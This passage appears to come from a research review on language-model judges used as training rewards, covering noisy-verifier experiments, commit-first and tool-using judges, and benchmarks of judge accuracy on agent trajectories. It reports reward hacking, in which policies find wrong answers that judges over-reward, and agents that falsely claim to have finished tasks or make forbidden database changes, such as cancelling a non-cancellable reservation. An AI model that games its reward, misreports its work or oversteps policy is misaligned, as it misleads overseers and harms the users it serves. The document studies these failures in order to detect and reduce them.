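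The two runs with J at 0.3 also show that J isn't the only thing that matters, since rejecting 70% of right programs did less harm than accepting 70% of wrong ones. In the equation, this difference comes from σ(p), the standard deviation of the rewards. When a policy is wrong 87% of the time, a strict judge accepts few programs, which makes σ(p) small. GRPO divides by σ(p), so each correct acceptance counts for more. By the equation, learning starts out a little more than twice as fast with the strict judge as with the lenient one.

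Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a broader set of experiments, mostly with the open model Qwen3 8B. The policy wrote short Python programs, and its reward was the share of three unit tests that each program passed. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes flipped every test result for a whole group of 16 programs, so GRPO favored the programs in that group that had passed fewer tests. At a flip rate of 15%, the average training signal is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 times its normal strength and still points in the right direction.

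With clean rewards, the policy's score on 90 validation problems peaked at 0.900, averaged over several runs. The peak was 0.892 at a flip rate of 15%, 0.880 at 30% and 0.817 at 40%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a flip rate of 30% made no visible difference. The policy's score rose from 0.540 to 0.603, compared with 0.600 under clean rewards, though there was only one run of each.

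Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the peak score for each combination, with false-positive rates down the side and false-negative rates (the share of passing results turned into failures) across the top.

| FPR \ FNR | 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| 15% | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.860 |
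| 30% | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.888 |
| 40% | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| 50% | 0.878 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.823 | 0.781 |

In the bottom-right cell, both error rates are 50%, so J is zero and the test results carry no information about correctness. Yet this run peaked at 0.781, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model.

The likely explanation is a second reward that the noise didn't affect. The training program gave −0.25 to any response without a block of code, and the untrained policy often reached the length limit before it finished its answer. A policy could therefore raise its score by learning to finish and present a program, even if it didn't learn to write better ones. The way the researchers injected errors made this signal stand out. For each group, they decided at random whether to apply each of two kinds of error. In half of all groups, exactly one kind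 was applied, so every program received the same test score and only the penalty for missing code could distinguish the responses.

The 0.781 figure also overstates performance because it averages the best checkpoints from single-seed runs. In four runs of the main experiment with a 50% flip rate, the peak scores averaged 0.599, but the average late in training was 0.355, below the untrained model's score.

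Formatting also complicates the results in the rest of the grid. The rise from 0.487 to 0.781 is about 70% of the gain from clean rewards, so much of the apparent tolerance for noise may come from the formatting reward, which had no noise. Plesner and colleagues say their records can't fully separate the two effects. The grid also can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because swapping the two rates leaves GRPO's signal about correctness essentially unchanged.

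### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors at random throughout training, so a wrong program that earned a reward once might earn nothing the next time. A real checker with a blind spot accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether such errors also average out. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measures and success criteria before collecting the data.

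Two groups of training runs used the same small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and the same 250 programming tasks. One group rewarded the model for passing each task's original tests, about three per task. These tests are "leaky", meaning some wrong programs pass them. The other group rewarded it for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. After 400 steps, Zhang scored both groups on new tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

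The policies trained on leaky tests finished 0.20 percentage points behind. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. Programs that passed the leaky tests but failed the larger set made up about 15% of rewarded attempts at both the start and end of training, so on average training did not make them more common. Repeat experiments with two other small models, run for twice as long, also found no increase, although one of them could easily have missed a modest one.

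The leaky tests still inflated training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found real bugs in 47.57% of them, an exploratory result with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger test set, such as invalid inputs.

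An average can also hide tasks where the reward is badly misleading. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the leaky tests, every passing program failed the larger set. In those groups, GRPO reinforced only programs that had bugs or that the larger set wrongly rejected.

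The wrong programs probably failed to spread because the leaky tests never gave them a higher reward than right ones. A right program and a wrong program that both pass get the same reward, so GRPO favors neither. Zhang also found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, which suggests that training mostly preserved existing mistakes.

The result is somewhat reassuring about weak test suites, but both groups improved by only 2 to 3 points on new tasks from the same benchmark, so there was little learning for the leak to disrupt. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives, unlike random ones, led to outcomes ranging from stalled learning to collapse. The damage depended on which wrong answers earned rewards, not just on how many did.

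### Judges as rewards in practice

Practitioners who already train agents on judges' scores report good results. OpenPipe's *RULER* documents a reward function that needs no labelled data. A judge compares several trajectories for the same task, usually four to eight, and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which GRPO uses as its reward. OpenPipe argues that a judge can compare attempts more easily than score one alone, and that GRPO needs only relative scores.

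OpenPipe reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. Its *Show HN* announcement calls these production tasks and says that OpenPipe's small trained models beat the best prompted frontier model on all four. W&B's *RULER* page, which advertises the method as part of a paid training service, describes the result as "matching or exceeding" hand-written rewards on three of four benchmarks.

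Both W&B and OpenPipe have a commercial interest in the method. Their comparison shows only that the judge did about as well as engineers' handwritten rewards, which may have had faults too. It doesn't include the judge's TPR or FPR.

Plesner and colleagues provide a more independent test. In two further runs, they replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and one test, then predicted whether the program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871, not far below the 0.900 from clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results. There was only one run per judge, but the weaker judge doesn't appear to have merely slowed the policy's progress toward the same score.

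### When training changes the judge's error rate

The main objection to the second position is that a judge's J can change during training. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that TPR and FPR may drift as the policy changes, and say the equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. But their experiments held both rates fixed. Unlike random errors, a judge's errors depend on what the policy writes, as Zhou argued.

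An invented example shows how this can reverse the outcome. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, 10% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of polished wrong answers. At the start, 30% of the policy's answers are right, 60% are clumsy and wrong, and 10% are polished and wrong. The FPR is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.21, which gives a respectable J of about 0.59.

Training first removes the clumsy answers, which raises accuracy but also makes polished answers a larger share of the remaining wrong answers. Once polished answers exceed seven-eighths of the wrong answers, the FPR passes 0.8 and J turns negative, even though the judge's standards haven't changed. From then on, training replaces right answers with polished wrong ones.

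Which position is right therefore depends on whether the policy can find a kind of wrong answer that the judge rewards more than right ones. If it can't, the judge's errors mostly slow learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. The leaky tests in Zhang's experiment could at most give wrong programs the same reward as right ones. But a language-model judge can give a wrong answer a higher reward, as in the school-arithmetic example, where a full solution with a faulty sum would outscore a terse correct one.

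In Zhou's self-play experiment, J fell to 0.06, which shows that training can remove most of a judge's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. At that level, the equation predicts very little progress per step, and a further small drop would reverse the direction of learning. A defender of the second position could say that the policy was still learning slowly, since J ended above zero, but learning that slow has hardly any practical value.

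Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure J early and not to expect more computation to help if J is zero or negative. An early measurement covers only the answers the policy writes at that stage, so developers would have to repeat it on new answers as training continues. Developers can also add a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its starting behavior. In Rad and colleagues' model, the penalty prevents total collapse when J is negative, but it also keeps the policy from reaching perfect accuracy when J is positive.

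## The third position: judges fail for reasons that can be repaired

A developer can detect a failing judge by measuring J on fresh answers and can limit the damage with a KL penalty, but neither step makes the verdicts more accurate. Some researchers try to repair the judge itself. They blame many of its errors on the typical procedure, in which the judge reads a finished answer and gives a verdict without consulting anything else. Zhou's judge is a clear case, since it accepted most wrong answers to problems it could solve.

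### Answering before judging

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to an answer of its own before it uses the policy's. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this commit-first judging. It has three steps:

1. The judge works on the question and writes down its own final answer.
2. It compares that answer with the policy's.
3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

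Zhou tested having the judge write its own answer before grading, using 128 school maths problems and answers from a policy that had already trained against the ordinary judge. The policy's answer stayed in the prompt throughout. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, and 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time. A Llama judge also improved, with J rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

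The improvement follows from what Zhou calls the independence bound:

FPR ≤ 1 − a

Here *a* is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is identical, and therefore also wrong, so the rate at which it accepts wrong answers can't exceed 1 − *a*. For a judge that solves 93% of these problems, that limit is 0.07. The measured rate was even lower, because two solvers that make mistakes separately rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

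The bound also tests whether a judge is working independently. The judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer failed this test, because its FPR was about ten times the bound. Zhou calls this pull toward the answer a judge is shown "anchoring". But a commit-first judge has to solve the problem itself, so it behaves like the hidden solver in Chen and colleagues' model.

The accuracy in the formula is easy to overestimate because policies tend to fail on harder problems, and the judge probably does too. If a judge solved 93% of all problems but only 60% of those the policy got wrong, the ceiling would be 0.40. A judge and a policy that had learned the same mistake could come close to that ceiling.

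Zhou also used the repaired verdict as the training reward, in a stricter version where the judge never saw the policy's answer and a program compared that answer with the judge's own. Over three self-play runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same problems, the ordinary judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, the stricter version's false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

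The policy's accuracy hardly changed in either experiment. The repair removed the false appearance of progress, but there is no sign that the policy got better at maths. The repaired judge also had an advantage in the Gemma comparison, because it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens while Zhou capped the ordinary judge at 256.

### When the judge can't solve the task

A judge's own answer is a useful standard only if it is usually right. Zhou applied commit-first judging to the 1,920 candidate programs from the earlier selection experiment and again kept the judge's top-rated program out of 16 for each problem. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the judge–truth gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Qwen3-14B was barely better than the 8B judge.

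Even for the capable judges, a gap of more than 20 percentage points is large. Programs are harder to compare than numbers because two correct programs can look quite different. Without an exact match, the independence bound no longer strictly applies.

Gozel tested the method separately on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it using the standard settings of DeepEval, a widely used evaluation package. Gozel then ran hidden tests that did not affect the selection.

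One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With the ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no program in either run scored well while failing the hidden tests.

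On a second task, reading durations such as "1h30m" from text, the same repair made the results worse. Highly rated failures rose from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75 with the repair. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input and passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks. The search apparently reproduced this mistake in one run, where the programs also ended up passing two-thirds of the checks while their average score was 0.99.

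As a precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and scoring its attempts with hidden tests. In this check, which cost about 15 pence, Opus solved the interval task in one attempt out of three and never solved the duration task. The judge's success on intervals therefore looks somewhat lucky, because the judge commits to a single solution and most of Opus's attempts at that task were wrong. If it had committed to a wrong solution, it would have compared every program with a faulty standard.

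Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and four small tasks can't show how often the repair would help. In the same paper, Gozel surveyed the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which the method would make sense, but none of them used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step while it could already see the answer, which is close to the instruction that failed with Zhou's judge.

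### Checking with tools

Some errors come from asking a language model to do without tools what a short program does reliably. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a poem that had to be at least 350 words long. A text-only judge reported 392 words and passed it, while a judge that could run Python counted 321 and rejected it.

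TIR-Judge, a system built by Xu and colleagues, alternates between reasoning, writing code and reading the output, and can run code up to three times per verdict. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 comparisons in which the better response was known. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict with clean code and the right format, 0.1 for a correct verdict with faulty code or formatting, and 0 for a wrong verdict. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, it received the full reward only if it ran no code, to discourage unnecessary tool calls.

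The table shows how often a judge built on Qwen3-8B gave the better response a higher score, when it scored each response separately.

| Judge | Tasks with known correct answers | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Python, without training | 56.7% | 27.1% |
| Python, after training | 70.3% | 66.8% |

Giving an untrained judge access to Python made it worse. Training explains much, but not all, of the later improvement. Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution, and it did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly better on chat and safety. They used TIR-Judge to choose among finished answers, where it beat a text-only judge of similar size. They left training a policy on its verdicts to future work.

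Code doesn't help with facts that are missing from the prompt. In an example from *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find the release date of the latest version of a technical report and answered 9 August 2025. A text-only judge replied that it could not confirm the date. A judge with a browser opened the report's page, found that the date was 19 September 2025, and rejected the answer.

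AJ-Bench contains 516 labelled trajectories from web research, work with files and databases, and office software. For the computer tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed each agent's recorded actions to recreate the machine's final state, so that judges could inspect the results. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted trajectories that were correct with the share of correct trajectories that the judge accepted. Tools raised the F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3.

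Those final scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of about 67 on a set where half the trajectories are successes. The benefit of tools also varied by task. For GPT-5-mini, they added 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks. Letting the judge take more steps in the environment helped, but asking it to reason harder before answering did not help consistently.

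F1 also doesn't show the false-positive rate, which *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports. After an agent finishes, the VeriCUA judge checks the machine's screen and files for evidence on each requirement of the task. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for a judge that viewed only the recorded screens. The TPR also fell, from 75.0% to 71.3%, but J still rose from 0.47 to 0.57. On a set of Android tasks, J rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

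VeriCUA's FPR is lower partly because it gave no verdict on 22% of the desktop attempts, which Sun and colleagues counted as rejections. A developer could leave these attempts out of training, but the policy would then get no feedback on the tasks whose results are hardest to inspect.

### Fitting the judge to known outcomes

A developer who has some trajectories with known outcomes can also use a judge's past mistakes to improve it. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this by rewriting only the rubric in the judge's prompt, without changing its weights. They wanted to reduce "over-crediting", their term for accepting failed attempts that sound successful.

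Their main data were 173 trajectories from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The state of the database afterwards shows whether it succeeded. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as agent and judge. The procedure, RubricForge, worked as follows:

1. The judge marked a few of the 85 training trajectories using a generic rubric.
2. A model read the trajectories that the judge had got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric to describe the evidence that the judge had missed.
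3. The researchers kept a new rubric if it agreed with the known outcomes on 26 other trajectories at least as often as the best rubric so far.
4. After about 200 judgments, they froze the best rubric and tested it on 62 trajectories from tasks it had never met.

The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had carried out the request and whether its tools had returned errors. In one test case, the booking system returned a message that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this attempt when using the generic rubric but failed it when using the fitted one.

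Of the 62 test trajectories, 52 had failed. The judge accepted 9 of these failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the fitted one. Quinn and colleagues describe this as over-crediting "roughly half as often", but the reduction is one-third, or three trajectories. With either rubric, the judge accepted only 2 of the 10 successes. The fitted rubric's J was therefore 0.20 − 0.115, or about 0.09, and its AUC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

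These verdicts would make a poor reward, because six of the eight test trajectories that the judge accepted with the fitted rubric had failed. The result carried over to new tasks within τ-bench, but the improvement came entirely from airline tasks, with none in retail. Quinn and colleagues fitted a separate rubric for a shopping benchmark, where false acceptances fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures. A stronger judge might make better use of a fitted rubric, but the evidence for this version of the repair is weak.

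Training the judge's weights allows larger changes, but the judge may learn a shortcut instead of the intended skill. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a judge of computer programs using known outcomes. About 85% of the training programs had failed, so the judge could earn a good reward by rejecting nearly everything without testing it. In one run, its reward rose while its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. To discourage this, the researchers gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the judge also produced a counterexample, an input on which the program demonstrably fails.

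Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, an unrelated system with the same name as Sun and colleagues' judge, trained a judge for computer-using agents and then used it to train a policy. The judge lists what has to be true if the task succeeded and decides whether the screenshots settle each point. If they don't, it sends a second model to inspect the live machine. The reward during the judge's training reflected both decisions:

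| Judge's verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Inspecting the machine therefore raised the judge's expected reward when the screenshots alone left enough doubt about the verdict. If the judge is right with probability p from the screenshots alone and q after an inspection, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without an inspection and q − 0.3 with one. When q is 0.9, inspecting gives the higher expected reward if p is below about 0.76.

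Training raised the judge's agreement with true outcomes on desktop tasks from 73.7% to 82.0%. Wang and colleagues then used the trained judge's verdicts as the GRPO reward for a small policy. With four attempts at each of 280 tasks, the policy solved 123 tasks at least once before GRPO training and 132 after it. When the untrained judge supplied the reward instead, the policy solved 128 after training.

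This is some of the most direct evidence for the third position, because the repaired judge produced a better agent as well as better verdicts. But the difference between the two judges is four tasks, and Wang and colleagues didn't include a policy trained on the true outcomes, which would have shown how much a perfect judge could add. The trained judge requested an inspection in only about 4% of its decisions while the policy was learning, so most of its advantage in that run probably came from reading screenshots better.

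### What the repairs have in common

Each repair gives the judge information that doesn't come from the policy's own account of its work, such as the judge's own solution, the contents of a file or web page, or lessons from attempts with known outcomes. This undermines a key assumption of Zhou's argument about panels, that a verdict depends only on how plausible an answer looks. For example, a judge with access to the database can check whether a booking was made, however convincing the policy's report is.

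Sun and colleagues turn this into an explicit rule. They call the agent's statements about its work "asserted" evidence and direct observations of the result "attested" evidence. The agent's claim that it saved a file can prompt the judge to look for it, but the judge can't mark the requirement as met until it finds the file. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. They report that their judge caught 97% of the failures they planted in trajectories and flagged 2% of clean trajectories. Planted failures are probably easier to find than those a policy discovers under training, because they haven't been selected for getting past a judge.

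All these repairs are hardest to apply to tasks with no checkable outcome. A judge can write its own research summary before reading the policy's, but two good summaries will differ, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer. With a browser, a judge can check the dates and figures in the policy's summary, and perhaps whether a cited source supports a claim, but it can't look up whether the summary gives the right weight to conflicting studies.

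Fitting a judge requires tasks with known outcomes. Developers can usually reward the policy with those outcomes directly, so a fitted judge is most useful if its skill carries over to tasks whose outcomes aren't known. Wang and colleagues trained their judge only on desktop tasks. Training raised its agreement with true outcomes by 8.3 percentage points on desktop tasks, but by only 4.0 points on phone tasks and 1.25 on web tasks.

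## Whether verdicts match what agents actually achieved

All three positions depend on how often judges' verdicts match agents' actual results. If a judge's J is near zero before training, the second position has no basis. If J is high, supporters of the first position have to show that training lowers it. Several groups have compared verdicts on agents' trajectories with human labels or with the final state of a database. The agents they used had not been trained against the judges, so the comparisons show how good a judge is at the start of training.

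### Web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early large comparison of LLM judges' verdicts with expert labels for agents that use a web browser. It covered 1,302 trajectories from four language models, on tasks ranging from shopping on a mock website to updating records in office software. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and reasoning to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Where two experts labelled the same attempts, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

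None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, which is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. At least three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted were therefore failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o and a text description of the final page, reached 69.8% precision and accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts.

The low precision partly reflects how hard the tasks were. On the three task sets for which Lù and colleagues list success rates, the experts judged roughly a quarter of attempts successful. At that rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply a false positive rate of about 12% and a Youden's J of about 0.7, so the judge separated successes from failures fairly well.

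The benchmarks' own rule-based checks are sometimes wrong when they disagree with a judge. They had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of successes. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named it.

The judge's errors also reversed the ranking of two agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's attempts and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% and 52.6%, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The rule-based checks also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, passing 29.5% of its attempts and 25.6% of GPT-4o's.

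Some of the judges' errors came from believing the agent. In one office task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another task, the agent's account was accurate, but the judge missed what the user had asked for. The user wanted the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent reported that it had put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

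### Phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that operate Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 trajectories, with two to four people reviewing each one, and judged 492 of them successful. The researchers combined six ways of prompting a judge with five language models to make 30 judges. The judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the trajectories. A plain prompt with 48 screenshots did about as well as the more elaborate methods, or better.

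Judges with similar accuracy could make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the trajectories that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trajectories were successes that the judges rejected, often because they looked mainly at the last screenshot and missed something the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In most of those, the agent failed to meet a condition in the request, such as choosing the nearest parking lot, or finished only part of the task.

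How much each kind of mistake matters depends on whether a judge is used to rank agents or to reward them. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with how well it ranked the agents, while its precision had a correlation of 0.00. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, so it orders judges exactly as J does. A cautious judge can have high precision but still rank agents badly if it rejects one agent's successes more often than another's.

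In training, a false positive directly reinforces a mistake. Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a hard task and all of them fail. If the judge accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. If one attempt succeeds but the judge rejects all eight, every score is equal, so the policy misses a useful example but the group does not teach it anything wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small phone agent with GRPO on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark with its own rule-based checker. The table shows how each reward source classified 205 labelled AndroidWorld trajectories, and the best success rate of the agent trained with that source. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

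| Source of reward | Successes accepted (of 78) | Failures accepted (of 127) | J | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 68 | 1 | 0.86 | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73 | 11 | 0.85 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 4 | 0.72 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73 | 18 | 0.79 | 39.9% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL were equally accurate, at 88.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lower J but accepted far fewer failures, and the agent trained on its verdicts did slightly better than the one trained on Qwen2.5-VL's. Wang and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when training ended. The rule-based checker's lead may also be inflated, since the same checker scored all the agents afterwards.

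### Consistency without correctness

Judges did much worse on customer service tasks. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four arrangements of safety checks. The benchmark scored each episode by comparing the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key.

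A GPT-4.1 mini judge read the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls, but not the answer key or the company's policy. It judged every episode twice, and Im counted a split decision as a pass. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
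| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |

The judge accepted 98.5% of the episodes that the benchmark scored as successes (TPR) and 92.3% of those it scored as failures (FPR), for a J (TPR minus FPR) of about 0.06. A judge that accepted every episode would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time.

High self-agreement is easy to reach when a judge accepts almost everything. A judge that accepted each episode at random with 95% probability would give the same verdict twice on about 90% of episodes. This judge was more consistent than that, so it was responding to something in the transcripts, but something that had little to do with whether the task had succeeded.

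A judge can make the same error every time, though researchers often report consistency as evidence that a judge is reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how honestly agents had reported incomplete work. A single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts on the same run 97.7% of the time. That agreement rules out random variation as a serious problem, but it does not show that the verdicts were correct.

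Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. *ARE-bench* (2026) compared a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge on 9,874 checklist items from research tasks, and the two agreed on 92.8%, mostly items that both passed. But of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek judge failed, the Qwen judge passed 648, more than a third. The researchers plan to collect human labels to find out which judge was right.

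### Forbidden changes to a database

An answer key can be wrong, so Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the episodes by hand, without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when it should not have. In one of the 11, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that airline policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge accepted the episode.

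The judge in the main experiment accepted all 11. Im had shortened the judge's input to save space, but it still accepted 10 when given the full transcripts. A simple rule that used no language model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for any change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

The table compares this rule with three judges that read full transcripts. The J values come from Im's weighted estimates for the whole set of episodes, with human labels for task success as ground truth.

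| Evaluator | Forbidden changes accepted (of 11) | Fully correct episodes rejected (of 55) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 10 | 3 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 | 0.64 |

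The comparison gives the rule an advantage, because Im used the answer key to determine whether each task called for a change. A developer without a key could specify this for each type of request, but the right response to a cancellation request depends on the ticket and the circumstances. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent made the right change, so it missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

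The missing policy explains little of the weaker judges' failure, since their results hardly changed when Im supplied it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, was much better without the policy and became too strict with it. It then caught every forbidden change but rejected 40 of 55 fully correct episodes. The few episodes it accepted were all correct, so such a judge might still be useful as a reward on hard tasks, where false positives do the most damage.

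Missing evidence can also make a judge too strict. In some episodes, Im had GPT-4.1 mini check each proposed change before the agent could make it. The judge rejected one legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the tool's output, but Im's software passed only the first 800 characters of each message to the judge.

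Eleven forbidden changes are too few for a precise error rate, and all the judges came from OpenAI. The labels for whether the agent had followed the policy were also uncertain, since the two annotators agreed on only 65% of episodes at first and 74% after clarifying the criterion. The broader finding is better supported, because the GPT-4.1 mini judge accepted about nine in ten failures under both the answer key and the human labels.

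### Why confident failures pass

In the cancelled reservation example, the agent did something it should have refused to do. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied another kind of failure, in which the agent says it has completed an action but the records show it hasn't. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when there is none in the database. Advani calls this "false success".

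Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench's public leaderboard and used text patterns to sort the 1,730 failures by their closing messages. In 616 the agent claimed success, and in 753 it admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer to a person or asked to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

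Five language models then judged about 300 of these trajectories, with five different prompts. The best AUC for telling false successes from true successes was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored at most 0.57. All five judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, but they scored close to chance even though they had the tool results.

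These scores exclude failures that agents admitted, which are much easier to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for trajectories with confident completion phrases than for those in which the agent admitted failure. Relying on what the agent says is sensible when agents are honest, since an agent that says it could not finish has usually failed, but it misleads the judge when the agent is wrong about its own work. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and the verdict changed in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

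Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the final message improved Sonnet's AUC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps, such as sending a payment. The judges saw a list of the agent's calls to the apps but no final message. The best AUC was 0.54, and Sonnet's ranged from 0.27 to 0.37.

All 200 AppWorld trajectories in this test had failed. Half of the agents had reported success and half had reported failure, and the AUC measured how well a judge could tell these two groups apart. A perfect judge of task success would have rejected all 200 and scored 0.5. Sonnet's scores below 0.5 mean that it rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures, but they do not show that it would confuse failures with real successes.

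Advani suggests that judges took a long list of actions as a sign of success. The average number of calls supports this only in part. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made more calls than agents that admitted failure (51 against 34), but on the easiest tasks they made fewer (23 against 37).

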